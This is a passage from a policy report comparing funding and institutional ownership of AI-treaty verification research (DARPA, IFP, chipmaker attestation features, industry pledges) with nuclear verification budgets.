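DARPA, the agency that ran Project Vela, now runs an AI programme called AI Forge with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). It gives university researchers access to advanced models and large amounts of computing power. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants, lists three subjects: interpretability (why AI systems behave as they do), control (keeping them within the limits their operators set), and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attacks).

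None of the ten research challenges on interpretability and control is about checking an agreement between states. DARPA often asks for "verifiable" evidence, but it wants to convince people who operate or oversee an American system. For example, an officer might need proof that an AI agent has stayed within its permissions. Unlike a treaty inspector, the officer belongs to the side that controls the computers and can inspect them at will.

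Some results could still be useful to an inspector. One challenge is to produce a complete record of how an AI system was made, with cryptographic signatures and training that other people can reproduce. A similar record could help show that the model running in a data centre is the one that evaluators tested. Another challenge, on confining AI agents, includes statistical auditing. The overseer checks a sample of actions because checking all of them would take too long, and recomputation relies on the same idea.

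AI Forge also provides some evidence about industry access. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met at a workshop and agreed on the research challenges. DARPA chose subjects that companies neglect because the work has no immediate commercial payoff, which is also true of treaty verification. But AI companies might expect more reliable systems to lead to military contracts, and they have less reason to welcome a device that could one day limit how much they train.

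DARPA has funded useful cryptography before. ARIA's thesis cites two of its programmes, SIEVE on zero-knowledge proofs and DPRIVE on computing with encrypted data. But neither DARPA nor NSF appears to have a programme dedicated to AI verification, nor does IARPA, the intelligence agencies' equivalent of DARPA. In August 2026 IFP was still asking DARPA and NSF to start such programmes.

### The Institute for Progress plan

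That request was one of 23 recommendations that IFP made in response to the AI employees' statement on pacing development. IFP doubts some of the statement's claims and does not want a slowdown now. It supports verification research because, without better tools, governments that wanted an agreement might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. Its main proposals on verification, and the costs it gives, are as follows:

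| Proposal | Who would lead it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A larger CAISI | Congress and CAISI | At least $84 million a year |
| AI Verification Consortium | CAISI and industry | Not given |
| Shared hardware testbeds | The consortium | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars for an ideal cluster |
| Prize competitions | CAISI and the consortium, with donors' money | Not given |
| A fully verifiable data centre | The consortium | Not given |
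| Verification research programmes | DARPA and NSF | Not given |
| Monitoring of foreign computing | Intelligence agencies | Not given |

The $84 million is for everything CAISI does. It comes from an earlier IFP proposal, so it may not include the consortium. IFP now calls it a minimum. Another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, has suggested $50 million to $100 million a year. The plan as a whole therefore has no cost estimate, and the $84 million is not a proposed budget for verification.

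IFP thinks the field needs a consortium because no organisation is currently responsible for having verification tools ready when governments need them. The consortium would decide what the tools have to check and by when, give grants to technical teams, provide test sites and advise diplomats. These are most of an institutional owner's tasks, but IFP says less about who would manufacture the finished equipment and maintain it for years.

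IFP cites an estimate, which it calls optimistic, that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. The 184 staff IFP wants for CAISI would be more than three times that number. Even if CAISI assigned only a small part of its staff to verification, it would probably have to train newcomers or take people from existing teams.

Hardware could be one of the largest expenses. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack of connected chips more than $3 million. IFP hopes AI companies and cloud providers will contribute equipment so that research teams can test prototypes on it, including ones that might damage it.

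IFP proposes two kinds of prize. Simple prizes would go to anyone who solved a clearly defined problem, such as working out what a data centre is doing from its power use and temperature. Early results, including Kimpson's, suggest this is fairly easy when the operator is not trying to hide anything, so IFP would reward methods that still work against deception. It also suggests prizes for faster cryptographic proofs. ZPrize, an earlier industry competition, awarded more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average improvements ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and the best result in one category was 150 times faster.

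Such prizes could start fairly soon, because federal law already allows an agency to run a competition with a nonprofit partner and accept private money for the prizes, as long as donors get no special treatment.

The other kind of prize is a much larger "grand challenge". Several teams would each receive a small cluster of AI chips and money for research. They would make mock agreements, for example to run finished models but not train new ones, and install equipment to check on one another. A team could then win a prize by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. In the British and Norwegian warhead exercise, by contrast, the host did not try to cheat. IFP acknowledges, however, that the contestants could not match a major intelligence service.

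IFP gives one megawatt as an example of the upper limit for each cluster, which is enough to power about 1,000 H100 chips. Those chips would cost about $30 million at $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing them. Three such clusters would cost more than CAISI's proposed annual budget. Much smaller clusters might be enough for early rounds, but a realistic contest would probably depend on borrowed hardware.

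The verifiable data centre would show whether the devices can work together without making AI too slow or expensive. IFP cites RAND's estimate for a different data centre, one secure enough to protect AI models from foreign spies, which would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at full commercial scale. IFP says the two projects should be separate because some verification devices could give spies another way in. RAND's figures indicate the scale of such a project but are not an estimate for the verifiable data centre.

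DARPA would build complete prototypes, and NSF would fund the underlying science. NSF has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, a programme for research organisations that tackle problems unsuited to ordinary university or company laboratories. IFP thinks some of this money could go to verification without a new appropriation, but verification would have to compete with other fields for it. If private donors offered to fund the work, IFP would prefer that NSF spend its money elsewhere.

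IFP cites Project Vela as a precedent for the DARPA programme and describes it as a project to verify the 1963 test ban. But Vela started four years before that treaty, which makes it a better precedent than IFP's description suggests, because governments have not agreed on an AI treaty either.

Intelligence agencies would look for large data centres abroad and try to find out what their owners use them for. NNSA funds the corresponding nuclear work under Proliferation Detection. The agencies may already do some of this AI work, but they publish little about their budgets, so any public total for AI verification leaves out an unknown amount of secret spending.

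### Action so far, and the case against CAISI

There has been little visible action on these proposals. NIST, like NNSA, appears to have no full-year budget for fiscal year 2027, so CAISI is probably still working with about $10 million. By early December nobody seemed to have set up the consortium. A few months is a short time to raise CAISI's budget or organise a consortium.

CAISI may also be the wrong body to lead the work. IFP concedes in a footnote that foreign governments might trust the technology less if the US government helped to develop it. CAISI's other duties could add to that distrust. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also restricts exports of AI chips to China. IFP considers this an advantage and wants CAISI to advise on export controls and help American companies stop Chinese developers from training models on the output of American ones. China would then have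 to accept equipment from a body that was also trying to slow down Chinese AI companies.

A conflict of this kind does not rule out cooperation. The American and Soviet teams in the Joint Verification Experiment came from laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. But each government sent its own specialists and could rely on its own measurements. China would initially have less trust in a device that CAISI had designed without Chinese engineers.

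IFP agrees that other governments should ideally take part in the research, or at least be able to observe it, but thinks the work is so urgent that speed matters more. The time saved this way could be lost later if other governments then need a long time to examine the device. In the Trilateral Initiative, experts thought the American and Russian governments might need 18 months to examine a machine built by the IAEA, and China might need as long to examine an American one.

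Another difficulty is that the consortium would need help from AI companies, which own the chips and know how their data centres work. These companies would also have an interest in choosing tools that are cheap, easy to install and not too good at catching violations. IFP wants intelligence agencies to attack the verifiable data centre, which would help expose weak designs but would not help if the companies had already persuaded the consortium to check the wrong things.

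The consortium could instead begin as a private project, funded by donors and run by a single manager. It might start sooner and look less like an arm of American policy. IFP considers this possible but thinks government involvement will probably be crucial. Without it, leading AI companies might not cooperate closely enough, and the engineers would have to guess what a future treaty would require them to verify.

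## What chipmakers and AI companies contribute

Companies own most of what a verifier would need to inspect. Nvidia's AI chips already have security features that a treaty could build on, although Nvidia developed them for its customers. Many employees of AI developers want tools for coordinating a slowdown. Anthropic has let outside evaluators start work with access much like an employee's. But chipmakers don't publish a budget for core verification research, and it is hard to find an AI developer that has pledged money, staff or computing time for it.

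### Security features in existing chips

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks on a chip's firmware, the basic software that runs the device. The manufacturer stores a number in the chip that identifies its public key, and keeps the matching private key secret. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next piece in the same way. If someone has altered a piece, its signature no longer matches and the chip does not run it.

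Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what a chip is running. The chip computes hashes of its firmware and settings and signs them with a private key stored inside it. The checker compares the hashes with expected values. Usually the checker also sends a random number for the chip to include in the signed message, so the operator can't reuse an old message.

Nvidia uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data centres. A program on each server collects the chip's signed measurements and sends them to another Nvidia service. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and reports a pass or fail. The check repeats daily or whenever the customer asks. It works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200 that Kimpson tested.

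Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or isolated while a processor works on it, so the server's owner can't read it. A company that rents a server asks for an attestation and, if the result is good, sends the key that unlocks its data. On many servers, Nvidia's version relies on a similar feature in the main processor, called SEV-SNP on AMD's processors and TDX on Intel's. A verifier would then have to trust both Nvidia and the main processor's manufacturer. Huawei also sells server processors with a protected area, based on a design by the British firm Arm.

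The manufacturers paid for these features because customers wanted them. A hospital may not want a cloud company to see its patients' records, and an AI developer that rents chips doesn't want anyone to copy its model. Secure boot makes it harder for criminals to hide malicious code in firmware. Fleet Intelligence is free, but it makes Nvidia's products more valuable by helping customers find failing or idle chips.

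### What a rival state could not conclude

If the United States told China that every chip in an American data centre had passed Nvidia's attestation, Chinese inspectors would be relying on an American company for the keys and the reference values. Nvidia's attestation software is open source, so they could check the attestations themselves, but they would still have to trust that Nvidia had certified only keys inside genuine chips. If Nvidia certified a key on an ordinary computer, that computer could produce valid attestations for a chip that didn't exist. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in China.

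Even an accurate attestation of the firmware shows very little about what the chip is doing, because a chip with genuine firmware can train a banned model. The inspectors would also need an attestation of the AI program, which would be useful only if they had already examined that program. Examining it might be practical for a finished model that answers requests, but much less so for research code that engineers change every day.

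Fleet Intelligence also covers only the chips that a customer enrols. If a company has 10,000 chips and enrols 9,000, it can show the inspectors 9,000 good results. The inspectors would have to find the other 1,000 some other way.

The last problem is physical attack. Cloud customers worry mainly about hackers and dishonest administrators, but a government breaking a treaty could take the server apart. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory, and used it to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. These keys let them forge attestations, including for servers that used Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel and AMD do not design their confidential computing features to withstand such attacks.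 The features could still be useful if inspectors sealed the servers and watched them with cameras, because the operator would then struggle to attach such a device unnoticed.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has also built software similar to the location check that Longview wanted. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, it likewise times messages between a chip and known servers, in this case Nvidia's own, to estimate which country the chip is in. It also uses attestation data, presumably to prevent another machine from responding in the chip's place. Nvidia introduced the feature first for Blackwell chips.

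Nvidia described the product as an optional service that customers install themselves, and denied that its chips contain any hardware for tracking. The software can read data from the chips but can't change how they work. A smuggler would not install it, but this is less of a problem for a treaty, because the parties could agree to install the software on every declared chip and treat a missing chip as a violation.

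An estimate of which country a chip is in may be too coarse for a treaty, however. If an operator moved chips from a declared data centre to a secret one in the same country, the estimate would not change. Inspectors would need trusted servers near each declared site to measure short distances, and they would probably not want Nvidia to own all the servers.

The software also records power use, how busy each chip is, and the condition of the links between chips. Researchers might be able to use these readings to tell training from other work. However, the readings come from the chip's own sensors and pass through a server the operator controls, so a cheating operator could probably falsify them more easily than readings from an inspector's own current probe.

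Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate a data centre's power use. Nvidia, which runs hundreds of thousands of AI chips in its own cloud, could presumably help researchers by giving them recordings from real clusters at little cost, with customers' details removed.

### Nvidia's objections to mandatory controls

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. At the same time, some American politicians wanted Nvidia to add controls to its chips. Nvidia responded to both in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, saying that its chips did not have hidden access and never should.

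Nvidia argues that hackers and hostile governments would try to take over any built-in control. One flaw could affect every chip with the same design, including chips in medical scanners and air traffic systems, and the owners couldn't remove it. Nvidia also argues that foreign customers would lose trust in American technology. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It prefers optional software that the customer knows about and controls.

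Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government held copies of the keys. Researchers soon found flaws in it. The best known, published by the cryptographer Matt Blaze in 1994, let users keep the encryption while locking the government out. This may be an even better warning for treaty verifiers than for Nvidia's customers, because a verification device could likewise appear to work after the party under inspection had disabled it.

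Nvidia's argument is strongest against secret access and remote shutdown. It is a serious objection to the flexHEG design that the Survival and Flourishing Fund requested, which would stop a chip from running instructions that broke the rules. It is much weaker against a network tap or power sensor, which the owner would know about and which cannot switch anything off. Publishing the design and letting both sides examine it would also address the complaint about secrecy, but not the worry that the device might have flaws.

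Nvidia's public position may also understate what it can do. The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, would require ways to check where advanced chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions. His account is plausible because Nvidia had already built software that does part of what the bill would require.

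The disagreement shows the risk of relying on companies for technical advice. A chipmaker knows best what its chips can do, but it has an incentive to tell the government that a requirement it dislikes is impossible to meet. Officials need their own engineers, with hardware to test, to judge such claims.

### Company research budgets

Chipmakers spend billions of dollars a year on research and development. Nvidia reported $12.9 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and its spending has grown since. For 2024, Intel reported $16.5 billion, AMD $6.5 billion and Huawei 179.7 billion yuan, or about $25 billion.

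These figures include the salaries of chip designers and programmers and the cost of trial chips. Intel's total also includes research on manufacturing, and Huawei's includes phones and telephone networks. None of the companies separately reports what it spends on secure boot, attestation or confidential computing. If Nvidia spent a thousandth of its total on these features, that would be $12.9 million, more than twice all the published core grants from donors, but outsiders could not identify that spending in its accounts.

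More detailed accounts wouldn't entirely settle how much these companies spend on verification. An engineer who improves attestation for banks may also improve it for treaty inspectors, and no way of dividing that engineer's salary between the two is correct. Since work done for customers counts as adjacent, the core part of these budgets may be zero, even though verification researchers benefit from billions of dollars of earlier work on the chips.

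### What outsiders need from companies

Researchers who want to build on existing chips need several things:

- **Firmware interfaces.** These are the commands and readings through which other software controls or monitors a chip. Without documentation, researchers have to work out by experiment what a reading means and whether an operator can falsify it.
- **Signatures on test firmware.** Secure boot prevents researchers from running modified firmware even on a chip they own. The manufacturer need not give away its signing key. It could sign the researchers' version, or supply development chips that accept other keys.
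- **Design files.** These would help reviewers look for hidden functions and design a tap for the links between chips.
- **Test hardware.** Researchers need current chips, servers and network equipment, including some that they can destroy.
- **Time on working clusters.** A device that works on one server may slow down or interrupt a job that runs on thousands of chips at once.

A donor can buy test hardware and rent a cluster, but a cloud company is unlikely to let a tenant cut into its network cables or clamp probes to its power supplies. Researchers can get documentation, signatures and design files only from the manufacturer. A bigger grant might pay for reverse engineering, but that is slow and may have to start again with the next generation of chips.

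### Why a company might help or refuse

Nvidia's best reason to help may be sales abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress is close to banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Nvidia can still sell the older H200 to China case by case. If Nvidia could prove where its chips were and what they were doing, American officials might accept limited exports of the newer chips instead of a ban. This would work only if Chinese customers were willing to buy chips that report their location and use, and the summons over the H20 suggests that many would not be.

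AI developers have a different reason to contribute. The technology that lets an inspector check a model without copying it could also protect the model from theft. A developer that expects inspection would probably prefer a sealed device with a narrow purpose to a team of foreign inspectors reading its code. Anthropic tried something similar in the British pilot of confidential safety evaluations.

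Companies also have good reasons to refuse. The firmware and design files contain trade secrets that would help a competitor, and a researcher who finds a weakness might publish it or let it leak. Any new device in a data centre gives attackers another way in. The Semiconductor Industry Association says unproven security features could damage trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

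Fear of a mandate may be the hardest of these obstacles to overcome. A chipmaker that helps researchers build a working prototype also helps show that a mandate is feasible, and so loses one of its best arguments against it. Confidentiality agreements could protect trade secrets but would not remove this conflict. A government might reduce it by promising to use the prototype only for a treaty, but the company would have little reason to believe that a later Congress would keep the promise.

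Chipmakers and AI developers may also want different things. An agreement to slow AI development could reduce demand for chips, while a developer might welcome it if its rivals had to slow down too. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports the Chip Security Act. Nvidia's trade association opposes it. AI developers could therefore be allies for researchers who need something from Nvidia, particularly since the developers are among its largest customers.

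### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The clearest sign that people in the industry want verification tools is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees dated 28 July 2026. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast to understand or control. It calls for the US government to support work with other countries on technical and governance methods for controlling that pace. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

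The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google (2%). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but Elon Musk's AI company was notably absent.

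Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on the necessary tools. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had already called in June for a way to coordinate a global pause.

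A company that slows down needs to know that its competitors are slowing down too. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that the AI companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, called for building the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". The statement itself does not use the word "verification", and some of the tools it requests could be laws or institutions.

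Signing a statement requires very little of a company, and this one asks the government to act first. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. If 2% of the signatories moved to technical verification research, a field of barely 50 people would grow by about half.

### What the companies have done since

The most concrete result so far is better access for outside evaluators. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting a team from an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work inside the company. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic was following its own safety commitments, and would examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside bank employees,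 and calls this the key step toward making any slowdown commitment verifiable. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work by November.

Evaluators with this much access can read internal documents and talk to the engineers, so they could notice a secret training run that no one could identify from power-meter readings. But the Chinese government would have no particular reason to believe evaluators chosen by an American company, which is why the arrangement is adjacent to core verification. It could still be useful practice, because the evaluators will learn which records they need and how to protect a company's secrets, much as the British and Norwegian teams learned about escorts and seals.

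Other companies are taking a weaker version of this step. In September, several of them signed a voluntary White House accord that included internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord's signatories, including Nvidia, also set dates in January for standards and board reviews. Audits of model safety are also adjacent spending. They might even slow core research in the short run, because several rich companies will be competing for the few people with both technical and governance knowledge.

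*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes audits that come much closer to what a treaty would need. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research depends on this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors would need a complete list of the company's chips and a reliable way to tell one kind of work from another. Researchers could develop these methods at AI companies long before governments agreed on a treaty.

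There is less evidence of new money. Fudan University describes plans by Anthropic's research institute to bring together officials, scientists and competitors to discuss a verifiable pause. These meetings could help set requirements but would not fund equipment. In November Amodei proposed five principles for AI legislation and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. The principles cover risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. They would create a need for verification tools, but developing tools for use between rival states is not one of the five.

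Anthropic could afford to support AI verification research. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announces a fund that will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve, and possibly more as the company grows. The fund might donate to nonprofits, but the announcement's main example is the effects of AI on jobs. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to that subject, about 40 times the published core grants for AI verification. Companies also help pay for alignment research through Britain's Alignment Project.

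### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies have jointly funded outside research before. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund has more than $10 million, only part of which came from the companies.

Little of the AI Safety Fund's money seems to have gone to verification. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, roughly half of the fund. The fund had asked for proposals on biological security, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 projects is about checking whether rivals are keeping an agreement. The closest are two studies of how to oversee or sanction groups of AI agents,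 which resemble the work in ARIA's Scaling Trust programme.

The fund received more than 100 proposals for those 11 grants, so it probably turned away some good ones. That suggests the subjects it covered were short of money, but it is not evidence about verification, because the fund had not requested proposals on that subject. The average grant was a little over $450,000, which could pay a small team to build and test a network tap on a few servers.

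The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. A verification project could fit that description, especially if the Forum's members agreed to lend it some chips.

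## The sums and the owners side by side

Nuclear verification in the United States receives roughly 20 to 60 times as much money a year as core AI verification research. The ratio could be as low as 4 to 1 or higher than 400 to 1, depending on which grants, years and parts of the nuclear budget one counts. A government agency keeps nuclear verification researchers and test sites together, whereas nobody in AI verification sets requirements or takes over finished tools.

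### Calculating the ratio

The two largest sums meant for AI verification hardware are the flexHEG round and Longview's call for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected donors to pay out $4.1 million for flexHEGs in 2024, and Longview Philanthropy planned to award $2 million to $10 million in 2025. Together they come to between $6.1 million and $14.1 million over two years, or $3.05 million to $7.05 million a year. Congress gave the Monitoring and Verification budget line $118.1 million for fiscal year 2025, which is about 39 times the annual AI figure if Longview awarded its minimum and 17 times if it awarded its maximum.

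This calculation counts planned funding as money already paid, and some of Longview's money was for enforcing export controls. The published core grants alone, including Tallinn's smaller flexHEG grants, total about $5 million. That is $2.5 million a year over the same two years, which makes the ratio 47 to 1.

Including 2026 widens the gap, because donors do not seem to have published any large core grants that year. Spread over three years, the same $5 million averages $1.7 million a year. Adding Longview's maximum would raise this to $5.0 million. Congress cut Monitoring and Verification to $102.8 million in fiscal year 2026, so the ratio is between 21 to 1 and 62 to 1.

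The AI money has been irregular, which an average does not show. The government's fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024, shortly before the flexHEG donors planned to make their awards, and Longview's call closed the following June. Nearly all the money may have gone out in that one fiscal year. If so, the ratio for that year was between 8 to 1 and 19 to 1, and there was almost no AI money to compare in the next. The average is still more useful, since a team may spend a grant over a year or more, but the recipients could not rely on getting that amount every year as they could with a regular budget.

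ARIA's £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme changes the ratio much more. It is worth about $65 million at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. The contract to build its Arena lasts up to three years, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, so it is reasonable to spread the money over three years. This adds $21.6 million a year and reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1. If the programme lasted five years, the ratio would be 6 or 7 to 1. The exchange rate matters less, since a change of five cents would alter the dollar value by only 4%.

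But Scaling Trust is adjacent spending, so a comparison that includes it should also include adjacent nuclear spending, such as the two detection programmes, which raises the ratio to about 30 to 1. A compromise is to include only ARIA's money for trust in physical objects and measurements. That was at most £6.6 million, or $5.7 million a year if the recipients spend it over 18 months, the longest period the call allows. The ratio is then between 10 to 1 and 14 to 1.

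The main results are as follows, in millions of dollars a year:

| AI spending counted | AI total | Nuclear spending counted | Nuclear total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG round and Longview's planned range, 2024–25 | 3.05–7.05 | Monitoring and Verification, FY2025 | 118.1 | 39–17 |
| Published core grants, 2024–25 | 2.5 | Monitoring and Verification, FY2025 | 118.1 | 47 |
| Core grants, 2024–26, without Longview's awards or with its maximum | 1.7–5.0 | Monitoring and Verification, FY2026 | 102.8 | 62–21 |
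| Same core grants | 1.7–5.0 | Arms control alone (a guess) | 30 | 18–6 |
| Same core grants | 1.7–5.0 | Monitoring and Verification plus detection, FY2026 | 711.8 | 427–142 |
| Core grants plus Scaling Trust | 23.2–26.6 | Monitoring and Verification, FY2026 | 102.8 | 4 |
| Core grants plus Scaling Trust | 23.2–26.6 | Monitoring and Verification plus detection, FY2026 | 711.8 | 31–27 |

The ratio of 427 to 1 is the least fair comparison, because the nuclear figure includes satellites and the search for secret weapons programmes, while the AI figure leaves out intelligence agencies' work.

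### Compared with Vela's early years

NNSA's budget also pays for things a young field does not need yet, such as help for working inspectors. Project Vela shows what the US government was prepared to spend when nuclear verification was new. ARPA requested $37 million for Vela for fiscal year 1962, or roughly $400 million in today's money. It had signed its first order for the research about two years earlier, and the flexHEG round was also about two years ago. Vela's request was some 80 to 240 times the yearly average for core AI verification research.

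Vela built satellites and large arrays of instruments, so this comparison has the same problem as the one with NNSA's detection programmes. The university research groups that Vela supported are more like the universities and small firms in the flexHEG round. The Vela groups received about $6 million a year until 1983, worth around $60 million in today's money in the early years and $20 million in the last ones. Even this part of Vela had at least four times as much money as core AI verification research has now.

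The field's youth therefore doesn't explain the gap. A better explanation may be that the United States and the Soviet Union were already discussing a test ban when Vela began. No governments are negotiating limits on AI training, so officials have less reason to pay for verification tools.

### Compared with what inspectors would check

One could also compare each field's budget with the size of the activity it is meant to check. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), NNSA's administrator asked the Senate for $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.4 billion for weapons. The request for Monitoring and Verification is $104.0 million, or about $3,200 for every $1 million in the total request.

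AI data centres cost far more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up forecasts of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets a total of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. For every $1 million of that, core AI verification research gets between $2 and $7. By this measure, nuclear verification is about 460 to 1,400 times better funded. The four companies spent more than $210 billion from July to September, or over $1.5 million a minute. At that rate, they take about three minutes to spend as much as all the published core grants, and a little over an hour to spend as much as a year of Monitoring and Verification costs.

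These figures only roughly indicate scale. The capital spending figure includes spending on things other than AI, and it leaves out Chinese companies and other American ones. NNSA mostly monitors other countries, so its weapons budget is only a stand-in for the activity that inspectors would check.

A more basic problem is that research costs do not rise in proportion to the activity being verified. Designing a network tap costs about the same whether inspectors will install ten or ten thousand. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four companies' capital spending has nearly tripled in two years, which would make AI verification look nearly three times worse funded even if every grant had stayed the same. The comparison is more useful for estimating what it would cost to install and run the finished equipment, or what the industry could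 afford to contribute.

The fairest comparison is between core AI grants for 2024–26 and Monitoring and Verification, which puts nuclear spending at roughly 20 to 60 times AI spending. Both figures are based on the purpose of the spending, and neither depends on how fast companies are building data centres. The comparison probably overstates the gap in research, because the nuclear figure includes support for IAEA inspections. Arms control work alone would be closer in purpose to the AI grants, and the guess of $30 million for it gives a ratio of around 10 to 1.

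### Who does each job

A larger budget would not by itself provide all six jobs that turn an idea into an inspector's tool. This is how they are divided at present:

| Job | Nuclear verification in the United States | AI verification |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for research | Congress, through NNSA | A few donors, with no regular budget |
| Employing researchers | National laboratories, with university partners | Small companies, universities and nonprofits |
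| Holding the test site | National laboratories and Pantex | Lucid Computing, for a small set of H100 servers. **Empty** for a working data centre |
| Setting requirements | NNSA with treaty negotiators, and the IAEA for safeguards | **Empty** |
| Attacking prototypes | Each side's experts, in joint projects | A government-funded red team, at one test bed |
| Taking over the finished tool | The IAEA for safeguards and the Space Force for satellite sensors. **Empty** for warhead checks | **Empty** |

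The unfilled roles of setting requirements and taking over tools are connected, because an agency that expects to use a device has a reason to decide how accurate it must be and what it must keep secret.

No treaty requires inspectors to authenticate nuclear warheads, but NNSA still keeps a test site and specialists for this work. An AI verification programme could likewise set up a test site and hire staff before a treaty requires it.

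### NNSA as an owner

NNSA already does considerable work on AI. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that NNSA and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024, looking for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Other agencies had not regularly run classified tests like these. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company* describes NNSA and Anthropic's work on a tool to detect when an AI model is giving out dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. The two are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

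Nuclear Threat Science, the part of NNSA that leads this work, had $148.0 million in fiscal year 2026. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* budget request would raise that to $200.1 million. Most of the program's listed work is on nuclear devices and materials, and the department does not publish the AI share. The department wants its experts to examine both open and proprietary language models and find out whether AI tools combined with publicly available computer codes could help an adversary with nuclear work.

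NNSA also works on chip export controls, and for 2027 it plans to give the laboratories more equipment and staff to help develop and enforce controls on semiconductors and the machines that make them. It expects to carry out about 10,000 technical reviews of export licence applications for many kinds of goods. Specialists who do such reviews could help verifiers decide which changes to a chip matter and which are routine.

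The laboratories also have useful facilities. Sandia makes radiation-hardened microelectronics for weapons, and Williams requested $51 million for a project to give it new clean rooms and chipmaking equipment. Sandia might be able to make simple, trusted parts for a verification device. The nonproliferation research budget contributes $3 million a year towards Tuolumne, an unclassified supercomputer at Livermore. Researchers might be able to test power meters there without an AI company's permission, but they would still have to repeat the tests on the machines AI companies use.

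None of this AI work is core verification, because Anthropic cooperates with the tests and the United States applies export controls without asking China to agree. But the work does give NNSA existing teams it could start from. A tenth of the Monitoring and Verification budget line would be about $10 million a year, twice the total of all published core grants.

NNSA seems unlikely to give AI verification much attention. Williams wants it to be "focused on weapons production". Williams also says NNSA struggles to recruit and keep skilled staff because private companies compete for them, and that 16.6% of its federal workforce would be eligible to retire by the end of fiscal year 2026. An AI programme would need many of the same people those companies want.

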